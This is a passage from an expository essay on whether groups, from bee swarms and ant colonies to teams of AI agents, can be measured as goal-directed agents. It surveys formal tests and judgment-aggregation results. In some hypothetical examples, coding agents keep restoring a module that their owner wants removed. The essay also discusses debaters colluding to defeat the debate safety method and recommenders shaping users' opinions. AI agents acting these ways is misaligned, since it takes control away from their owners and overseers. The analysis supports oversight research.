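The stop signals cancel out because they remove equal numbers of bees from both sides, but they still affect the outcome by keeping u high. Without them, an evenly split swarm has so few uncommitted bees that ρu is less than α, so any lead shrinks and the swarm remains split. With enough stop signals, ρu exceeds α, and a chance lead of a few bees grows until one site reaches the quorum.

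In the model, bees also recruit and signal more strongly for a better site and are slower to abandon it. The same level of signalling can therefore break a tie between two good sites but leave a swarm undecided between two poor ones, which gives scouts time to find a better site. Bose, Reina and Marshall (2017), in *Collective Decision-Making*, consider this *value-sensitivity* a principle that guides the decisions of both individuals and groups.

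A swarm that chooses one of two equal sites has reached a consensus without preferring that site. According to *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, animal groups facing two identical options typically settle on one at random. Mutual attraction can be enough to cause this. In *Social attraction mediates collective foraging decisions in invasive yellow-legged hornets*, wild hornets could feed on diluted honey at two identical feeders. The researchers found lopsided distributions in 36 per cent of observations with fewer than 50 hornets, 22 per cent with 50 to 99, 68 per cent with 100 to 149, and seven of the eight observations with 150 to 199. An observer who saw only one large group might conclude that it was pursuing a particular feeder. Repeating the choice with the feeders swapped would expose the mistake.

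### Laws of perception

Psychologists have found regular relations between the strength of a stimulus and how quickly and accurately people respond to it. Reina and colleagues simulated swarms to test whether the same relations hold for them, with the quality of a nest site as the stimulus.

| Law | What it states for an animal | What the simulated swarms did |
|---|---|---|
| Weber's | The smallest difference it can detect is a constant fraction of the stimulus | The smallest detectable difference grew in proportion to the average quality of the sites |
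| Hick–Hyman | Reaction time rises with the information to be processed | Decision time rose exponentially with the number of sites |
| Piéron's | Reaction time falls as a power of the stimulus strength | Decision time fell as a power of site quality |

More signalling made decisions faster but made similar sites harder to distinguish. Larger swarms were more accurate because chance events among a few bees had less effect. According to the fitted curve, increasing a swarm from 50 to 500 bees reduces the smallest detectable difference by about three-quarters.

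These results are predictions from a model, and Reina and colleagues say that experiments must still confirm them. The one earlier test they know of on a real colony-level decision, in the rock ant *T. albipennis*, did not find Weber's law. They suggest that rock ants may face less pressure to decide well the first time, because a colony that splits between two nests can reunite later in the better one.

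A swarm could obey all three laws without having a goal. Reina and colleagues cite a proof that Piéron's law holds for any simple device that accumulates evidence at a rate proportional to the stimulus. Obeying the laws would show that swarms weigh options much as brains do, but a set of leaking buckets under dripping taps could behave in a similar way.

### A puzzle for ants and people

*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, December 2024) describes an experiment in which groups of ants and groups of people had to move a T-shaped load through two doorways. The load fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and most of the obvious moves are wrong. Longhorn crazy ants pulled a small, food-scented version towards their nest. People pulled a large version on wheels, using handles that measured force. Some groups of people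 could talk, while others wore masks and glasses and could not speak or gesture, so they communicated mainly through the forces on the load, as the ants did.

Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, a commentary on the experiment, gives these success rates:

| Solver | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One ant | Solving the puzzle at all | Very few |
| About 7 ants | Solving the puzzle at all | About 50% |
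| About 80 ants | Solving the puzzle at all | 100% |
| One person | Solving it in under 13 attempts | About 60% |
| People who could not talk | Solving it in under 13 attempts | About 17% |
| People who could talk | Solving it in under 13 attempts | About 75% |

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simulation. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a large group, one newcomer can hardly change that direction, so the load keeps moving, and this steady motion acts as a short-term memory that no individual ant has. When the load hits a wall, it slides along it and often reaches the opening. In a small group, the load wanders and gets stuck.

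Although this memory belongs to the group, the goal could belong to the individual ants, because each ant that joins already pulls towards the nest. The group gives them a better way to reach a goal they share.

Silent groups of people also followed the load's motion, but they did worse than individuals. They tended to try the most obvious move first, perhaps because people who cannot discuss a plan go along with what they expect the others to choose. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, groups that could talk performed about as well as their average member, and no better than their best. Group size matters less when a task is easy. Popular Science reports that ant groups of nearly every size managed the simpler mazes.

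Individual ants of the same species may not need to have the colony's goal to serve it. According to *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, some ants that are not carrying the load remove gravel-sized beads from its likely path, which speeds up the transport. A fresh scent mark from another ant triggers the clearing, so an ant that clears a bead may know nothing about the load or where it is going. An experimenter could lay a false trail of fresh marks away from the nest. Ants that cleared it would be responding to the scent alone, and the time the colony took to abandon the path would show how well the colony as a whole corrects the mistake.

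### Replacing the members

If a preference belongs to a colony, it should survive the gradual loss and replacement of the ants. Experiments that disrupt colonies have come close to testing this. In *Ant Scattering*, Goodland (2023) dispersed the ants in *T. rugatulus* colonies and found that they gathered again but had more difficulty reaching a consensus. PBS describes an experiment in which researchers removed ants from different parts of a colony to imitate predators. One of the researchers, O'Shea-Wheller, took the colony's coordinated response as a sign that it works as a unified living thing. Sasaki doubted this, because removing starlings from the edge and centre of a flock might well produce similar results.

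Replacing workers would also not be enough to settle the question, because a colony's preference for dark nests would survive if every new worker were born with it. A learned preference is more informative, such as the greater weight that colonies gave to entrance size after experience with it. An experimenter could train two colonies in this way, then remove the experienced scouts from one gradually and from the other all at once, leaving untrained nestmates to take over. If the preference survived only the gradual replacement, the ants must have passed it on to one another.

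The owner of a team of AI agents could run both parts of this test. They would first give a single agent and the whole team the same choice between two repairs, with and without an inferior third option. If the team's ranking proved more stable, the owner would replace the agents with fresh copies, one by one or all at once. A preference that survived replacement all at once would have to come from something the new agents also had, such as the underlying model, the instructions or the code base. If the preference survived only gradual replacement, that would point to something the agents pass to one another.

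### Selection on the colony

Most worker ants do not reproduce, so their genes spread mainly through the colony's success. Ofer Feinerman, who worked on the puzzle experiment, told SciTechDaily that the ants in a nest are sisters with common interests and that "cooperation greatly outweighs competition" among them. Colonies whose scouts recruited badly would have left fewer descendant colonies. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* attributes the collective rationality of animal groups to this kind of group-level selection.

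Bourrat and Barron note that their relocation test aligns with the criteria biologists use to identify units on which selection acts, so the insect colonies that pass it are also likely to be such units. Living in a group does not by itself make the group a unit of selection. Bourrat and Barron recall that biologists in the 1960s rejected the claim that animals commonly behave for the good of their group or species, because it ignored how selection acts on individuals.

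Selection also gives an observer reason to expect a particular goal before the experiment starts. A colony that moves into a weak, exposed nest is likely to lose brood, so a biologist can predict that colonies will favour dark cavities with small entrances and then test that prediction. This partly meets DiFrisco and Gawne's demand that evidence for a goal include more than the outcome itself.

Unlike ant colonies, most groups of AI agents have not been shaped by selection acting on the group. Developers train the agents separately, an owner puts them together, and nothing has weeded out combinations of agents whose habits clash. The ant results therefore give little reason to assume that such a group will behave consistently, so its consistency has to be measured. AI groups are more comparable to colonies if a developer trains the agents on a shared reward, or repeatedly copies the teams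 that score best and discards the rest. Selection then acts on the team and favours whatever raises its score, including behaviour the developer never intended.

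## Formal tests of whether one system is an agent

Observers can't use natural selection to propose a goal for an AI system in advance, so they usually have only its behaviour as evidence. Under Dennett's intentional stance, an observer judges a proposed goal by how well it predicts behaviour, but Dennett gave no way to calculate how much the goal improves prediction. AI researchers have since turned his idea into three formal tests designed for single systems.

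### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is too cold, start heating". An *agent* is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer works out how probable the recorded actions are under each kind of description. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

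P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over many possible goals, and D is their probability averaged over many possible rules.

A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing how it reacts to temperature. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that only reacts to the position on the board. Describing those reactions takes a very long list of numbers, but describing the network as trying to win takes only a few words, so the agent description is better.

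Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four balloons. The balloons were the possible goals, and the possible devices reacted only to the square in front of them and to their own last move. In the table, each point lower means that the description made the actions about 2.7 times more probable.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
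|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times more probable than the device description did. The agent description also made the path more probable when the triangle took a clumsy route, because few simple rules would have led the triangle to that balloon.

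Two rows show how much the result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. The agent description scored better in the fifth row only because Orseau and colleagues let the goal change along the way. With a fixed goal its score was 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device. In the last row the formula gives a 92 per cent probability of a device, but giving each of the four moves an equal chance would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The formula only compares the two descriptions, so it can give a high probability to one that fits badly if the other fits slightly worse.

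In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether a system's internal workings are consistent with it having beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on those beliefs. This requires a model of the internal workings, which an observer of a team or a market rarely has.

### Changing what actions do

A record of behaviour does not show whether a system pursues an outcome or produces it by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not adapt if somebody widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would adapt if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

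They illustrate their procedure with a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so choosing right wins it 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter lists three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy. The procedure then has four steps:

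1. Change each variable and mechanism in turn, hold everything else fixed, and record what responds. The mouse needs many rounds to learn about each change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, or the ice now usually makes the mouse slip, its policy changes.
2. Find out what matters to the mouse for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese.
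3. Find out whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops adapting to the location of the cheese.
4. Label the choice a decision and the cheese its *utility*, meaning what the decision serves, and assign both to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the agents under certain assumptions. The strongest are that every agent always chooses optimally and that the experimenter can change any mechanism in a way the agents can notice.

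A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because their policies no longer change after training. The goal-directedness of a simple system may therefore come largely from whoever designed or trained it.

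The procedure can also expose mistakes in a safety analysis. Other researchers had proposed that a recommendation system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If recommendations began to affect people's opinions differently, the click data would change, which would change the model and then the system's policy. By their definition, such a system influences its users in a goal-directed way.

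### Goal-directedness in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the mouse would no longer count as an agent if the experimenter described the same situation without labelling any variables as mechanisms. They also want to measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of only whether it is. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

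A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because a system may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that is possible in the situation. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it on average, which assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. These are the *maximum entropy policies*. For a single decision,

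MEG = max E[log m(a) − log(1/n)]

Here a is the action the system takes, m(a) is the probability a maximum entropy policy gives that action, and n is the number of available actions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and max means using the maximum entropy policy that best predicts that behaviour. If the system makes several decisions, the observer adds up their terms.

Suppose a mouse chooses between two paths and takes the one with cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction is the policy that also takes this path 90 per cent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the average of log m(a) is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or −0.47. Random choice gives log ½, or −1, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.53 bits. A mouse that takes the path with cheese half the time scores 0, and one that always takes it scores 1. At 80 per cent, the case that MacDermott and colleagues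 work through, the score is 0.28 bits (they use natural logarithms and get 0.19).

The observer needs to consider a range of competence levels because assuming the wrong one can lower the score. A mouse that reaches the cheese 90 per cent of the time would score only 0.32 bits if the observer assumed a 99 per cent success rate. If the observer assumed that the mouse never fails, a single mistake would make the score minus infinity.

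A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the score for avoidance if it needs to be distinguished from pursuit. Scores also grow with the number of decisions, so a hundred such choices score 53 bits. MEG is therefore best read as the amount of evidence for a goal, not the strength of a desire.

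When the goal is unknown, the observer chooses some variables the system might care about, calculates MEG for every possible goal over those variables, and reports the highest score. For the mouse there are only three possibilities: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and being indifferent. Larger problems have too many goals to list, so MacDermott and colleagues search them with a neural network, which may miss the highest-scoring one.

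One test of goal-directedness used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a traveller must reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 for its true goal. Enlarging the target from one square to four lowered the optimal policy's score to 18.9, because many other policies would also reach such an easy target. With the one-square target, the search for an unknown goal averaged 34.3. It should have scored at least as high as the true goal, so it probably missed the best candidate.

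More worryingly, a policy that strayed at random about a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the true goal, but 26.1 for the best goal the search found. This is probably because a maximum entropy policy seldom makes serious mistakes, whereas this policy strayed just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. An overseer who looked only at the best-fitting goal could therefore be wrong about what the policy was built to do. Orseau and colleagues model an agent as this kind of policy, one that takes the best action but occasionally makes random mistakes, so their test and MEG could disagree about the same behaviour.

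### Whether the verdicts are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three cases in which trying makes no difference: a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, a stone craves cheese but cannot move, and a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is as good as any other in these cases, so it is indistinguishable from pursuit of the goal.

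MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, so the mouse's MEG for reaching cheese is zero in a grid without any. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is a problem if MEG is supposed to reveal what the mouse wants, but not if it measures the evidence for that, because a grid without cheese provides none. Testing the mouse in a grid with cheese avoids this problem. It is harder to fix how MEG treats a mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese. The mouse may search very methodically, but its score is still zero because the calculation uses the real grid, not the one the mouse believes in.

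Their objection about granularity applies to every test of this kind. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the cheese for something else, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. An overseer only needs to test the distinctions that affect what to do. For example, the owner of a team of coding agents needs to know whether they want to keep one old module or any code that passes the tests, because stopping them would take a different change in each case.

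The computability objection applies directly to groups. Rajcic and Søgaard consider two mice in the grid that move simultaneously. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the observer has to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If each mouse also reasons about what the other expects, that reasoning has no natural stopping point.

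The loop is partly a result of how the example is set up. If time is divided into small steps and each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears, but the exponential growth remains. Treating one mouse as part of the other's surroundings makes the calculation manageable, but it gives wrong predictions if the mice change their policies in response to each other.

They also think that looking inside the system may not help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since different weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because a goal that is hard to read from raw weights may be easier to read from the network's activity.

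Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, offer a more general argument. They hold that anyone who calls a system an agent has made four choices, which together form a *frame*:

- **The boundary.** A stick may or may not be part of the person who is using it to feel the way.
- **The source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes.
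- **What counts as a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- **What counts as adapting.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything counts as an agent if the observer gives it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. But such a goal doesn't help predict what the system will do, just as the beliefs Dennett imagined for a lectern don't help predict what the lectern will do.

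Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that whether a system counts as an agent depends on them. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track. Both descriptions are correct, and an engineer designing the brakes knows which one to use. Similarly, an owner who wants to stop a team from restoring a module has reason to draw the boundary around things the owner can change, such as the agents' instructions and shared notes. Abel and colleagues suggest that a frame might be chosen by how useful it is for prediction or explanation, although they leave open which principles are defensible.

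Once the observer states the frame, others can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that MEG describes how well a model fits a system, but that fit is objective in Dennett's sense. They also accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly. The main danger is that an observer could try several frames and report only the one that gives the preferred answer. To prevent this, the observer should state the purpose, the boundary and the candidate goals before looking at the data.

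Levin's standard is whether certain tools work on a system. It is also relative to a purpose, but it requires control as well as prediction. A team could have a high MEG score for keeping the module even if no change to its instructions would alter its behaviour. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* is closer to Levin's standard because it involves intervention, but the experimenter mostly changes the consequences of actions and does not try to rewrite the goal.

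### Measurements on language-model agents

A language model may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations with the formula

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

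This has the same form as Lee and McShea's formula for persistence, except that a score of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, not that it pursues the goal perfectly.

In one task, a model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block. They used those errors to simulate the towers the model would build if it took the same care in the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. GD is then 0.75, because the model achieved 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random towers.

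Most of the eight models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, scored below 1 (full goal-directedness) on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when height estimation was only one part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The models were available in early 2025, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

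Everitt and colleagues distinguish low goal-directedness from the decline in performance that comes with longer texts. But combining several skills may itself be an ability, and a model that lacks it would appear to have low goal-directedness. The experiment also tests only goals that the user assigned, so a high score shows that a model applies its abilities to following instructions, not that it has goals of its own.

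Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a complete text map of a grid and told it to walk to a goal square. The model made optimal moves 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts.

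When Arghal and colleagues added a useless key to a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. If so, a tendency from training competed with the goal in the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers used to extract information from a model's internal activity. One type of probe identified what was in each square with about 70 per cent accuracy, and on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They treated these predictions as a map of what the model believed about the grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on this map, which suggests that many mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a failure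 to pursue the goal.

This is a partial answer to the problem of the mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese, but the evidence is limited. Some of those matches would occur by chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87 per cent) slightly better than the decoded map (about 83 per cent). When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, they could change its choice of move only by intervening in all its layers at once. The flatworm researchers changed an electrical pattern and got a different number of heads, but nobody has yet shown as clearly that the map in this model guides its behaviour.

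### Where a collective begins and ends

All three tests depend on knowing in advance what the system is and what it can do. The researchers knew this in a grid world because it has one traveller and four moves. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. MacDermott and colleagues need a list of decisions and the outcomes they might serve. Kenton and colleagues need a full set of variables, and if the true utility is missing from it, the experimenter will mistake the causes of that utility for the utility itself.

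A hypothetical case shows how much the boundary can matter. Two coding agents keep an old module in place. Each day, a shared list randomly assigns one of them to restore it, and only that agent does so. The candidate goal is that the module exists at the end of the day.

| What the observer includes | Why | MEG per day |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, without the list | It restores the module on half the days, apparently at random | 0 bits |
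| One agent, with the list | On its own days its choice is decisive and always right (1 bit), and on other days its choice makes no difference (0 bits) | 0.5 bits on average |
| Both agents as one system | Three of their four joint actions keep the module, and they always take one of the three | 0.42 bits |

All three scores are correct, but they do not show which boundary to use. Choosing the boundary with the highest score does not solve this, because the observer can raise the score by choosing different variables. In the extreme case, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs.

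Listing the actions becomes harder as the group grows. Five agents with ten possible edits each have 100,000 joint actions, and a market has far more. The list may also omit actions that matter, such as leaving a note that another agent reads a week later.

Changing the consequences of actions does not settle where one agent ends and another begins, either. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a person and a robot assistant who shared one utility, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it. If the procedure gave the same result for a team of agents with a shared prompt, the team could really be one agent or the result could be a mistake, and the procedure provides no way to tell which.

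## When a group can be modelled as one agent

If a test classifies a team of AI agents as a single agent, the team's owner needs a way to check the result. Philosophers have studied the related problem of how a group can hold judgments of its own. A group whose judgments contradict each other cannot act coherently on them.

### Judgments that most members reject

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from a problem that legal scholars found in courts with several judges. A court has to hold a defendant liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and otherwise not. Three judges see a case as follows:

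| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. To be consistent on all three questions, the court has to overrule at least one majority. It can vote only on the premises and find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree, or it can find the defendant not liable and reject a premise that two of them accept.

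A group can even adopt a view that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points and so opposes the purchase. But two of the three accept each point, so if the group votes on each point separately, it will buy the guard.

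Replacing majority voting with another rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments, including everything that follows from them, if it meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that rational members could hold.
- It gives every member the same weight.
- It treats every proposition alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

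The proof for three people supposes that one person accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each, so the group has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, it has to accept "both P and Q" to be complete, but that implies P, which the group has rejected.

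Groups can avoid the problem by giving up simple majority voting on every question. They can let one person decide, let the votes on the premises determine the conclusion, or require a larger majority, which can leave questions open. List and Pettit show that a threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions when there are three questions, but the court above would then decide nothing. Majority voting does give consistent results if the number of members is odd and they can be ordered in a line so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. To stay consistent, a group that answers every question and cannot count on such an ordering must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

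The same thing could happen in a *pipeline*, a chain of automated steps in which each step's output feeds the next. Suppose three AI agents review an old module, and the pipeline deletes it if a majority agrees on each of three points: that nothing uses it, that a replacement exists and that the deletion is reversible. If each agent doubts a different point, every point still passes by two votes to one, and the pipeline deletes the module even though all three agents would say no if the owner asked them whether to delete it. An overseer therefore has to examine both the agents and the rule that combines their answers. In this case, the decision goes against the agents' views but still depends on something the owner controls, because the owner wrote the rule.

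A group needs more than consistent judgments to be an agent. On List and Pettit's later account, as Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, the group also needs states that motivate it and the capacity to process its judgments and motives. *Collective Wisdom* adds that a group needs an organisational structure for forming joint judgments, such as a voting procedure, which a random crowd of pedestrians lacks. This account suits courts and committees but is hard to apply to ant colonies or flatworm tissue, whose parts do not vote on propositions.

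### Causal games

Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by looking only at behaviour. They call a group a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They make this precise using *causal games*, diagrams of decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows showing what affects what. As in *Discovering Agents*, each variable has a mechanism, and the mechanism behind a decision is the decision-maker's policy.

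In a causal game, each agent's best policy can depend on the policies of the others. A standard example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers opera and the other football. If they go to the same event, the person who prefers it gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, neither gets any points. Each person's policy is the probability that they choose opera. A *solution* is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. This game has three solutions: both choose opera, both choose football, or each chooses their own favourite with a probability of two-thirds. Causal games can therefore represent the kind of loop that Rajcic and Søgaard described for two mice, although large games may still take too long to solve.

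Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as a variable whose policy *responds rationally* to some utility. A policy does this if it meets a chosen standard of rationality for every setting of the other mechanisms. The usual standard is best response, meaning that no other policy would give a higher expected utility while everything else stays fixed.

Even a coin meets this definition, because every policy is a best response to a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that behaves differently, given the same inputs, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes a coin with fixed odds, but not a policy that changes haphazardly whenever its surroundings change, even if its utility is constant. The observer therefore still has to check that the proposed utility rules out some behaviour.

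### Replacing many agents with one

The test for a group is whether a model with one agent is a *causal abstraction* of the model with all the members. Engineers rely on something similar when they predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without tracking its molecules. The observer needs two translations, one for outcomes and one for interventions. There are then two ways to predict the result of an intervention:

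1. Intervene in the detailed model, work out what the members do, and translate the outcome into the terms of the one-agent model.
2. Translate the intervention first, and work out what the single agent does.

The one-agent model is valid if it gives the same probabilities as the detailed model for every intervention the observer has included, and when nobody intervenes. The abstraction is *strong* if, in addition, each possible setting of the one-agent model can result from some intervention on the detailed model.

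Two agents with the same goal can fail this test. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose between two options. They get 1 point if both choose the first option, 2 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. The options could be an old and a new file format. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new format. Two separate agents can get stuck with the old one, because neither gains by switching alone, so the one-agent model can predict the wrong outcome. Its prediction is correct if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice.

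Whether two coding agents with the same prompt form one agent may therefore depend on how they reason about each other. The owner could test this by moving both to the old format. If they act as one agent, they should return to the new format. If each responds only to what the other is doing now, they will keep using the old one. This also supports the view of Kenton and colleagues that their procedure was wrong to merge a person and a robot into one agent because they shared a utility.

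### The actor and the critic

*Actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, show how a pair can have a goal that neither part has. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and so the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. Neither part has the goal of maximising the actual reward, but the pair can be modelled as one agent with that goal.

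Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version with two actions, two states and a critic that predicts perfectly. In an example with invented numbers, action A leads to the good state 30 per cent of the time, and action B 80 per cent of the time. The chance of a reward is 90 per cent in the good state and 10 per cent in the bad one. The critic predicts a reward of 0.34 for A and 0.74 for B, so the actor chooses B. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.26, and the actor switches to A.

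One agent that maximised the reward would make the same choices as the pair. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the rewards and the effects of the actions, and that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair. Kenton and colleagues had drawn the same one-agent diagram as a possible alternative but not explained why it was legitimate.

The result matters for safety because a standard method of analysing incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state of the world. Together they do have a reason, since the state determines the reward. An overseer who analysed them separately would miss this incentive.

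The proof covers only some interventions. The one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it does not predict what happens if an engineer freezes the critic's predictions. The actor would then keep choosing the same action even if the rewards changed. Stopping the pair from pursuing the reward requires the two-part model, because it shows where to intervene. A real critic also has to learn, and until its predictions are good, the pair may not behave like a reward maximiser.

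### When a collective agent cannot form

It would be useful to know in advance that a group cannot become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind in Proposition 16. Suppose the one-agent model is a strong abstraction and does not merge different inputs to the group's decision into one. If the members' policies do not respond to changes in any other mechanism, then the group's decision in that model cannot be that of a non-trivial agent.

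The reasoning is that a non-trivial agent must change its behaviour between two situations even when its inputs are the same. In a strong abstraction, interventions on the detailed model can produce both situations. But the members' policies are fixed, so members with the same inputs behave the same way in both, and the group's behaviour cannot change either.

The condition about inputs prevents a false impression of change. For example, reviewing agents might always approve small code patches and reject large ones. If the one-agent model records only that a patch has arrived, and most patches are small one month and large the next, the group will seem to have become stricter even though no policy has changed.

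The proposition gives only limited assurance about teams of language models whose weights are fixed after training, because a model with fixed weights can still behave differently after reading a note from another agent. If the observer counts every note and message as an input, the policies are fixed, but the one-agent model has to preserve all those inputs and is hardly simpler than the original. If the observer leaves the notes out, the policies seem to respond to one another and the proposition does not apply.

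Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such results to check *debate*, a safety method in which AI models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate fails if the opponents collude and pursue a shared goal. Proposition 16 could help rule out such collusion for debaters with fixed policies, but not for debaters that developers continue to train against each other.

### Countries as agents

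An exact match between the two models is too much to expect of most groups. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore measured how closely a one-agent model fits, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

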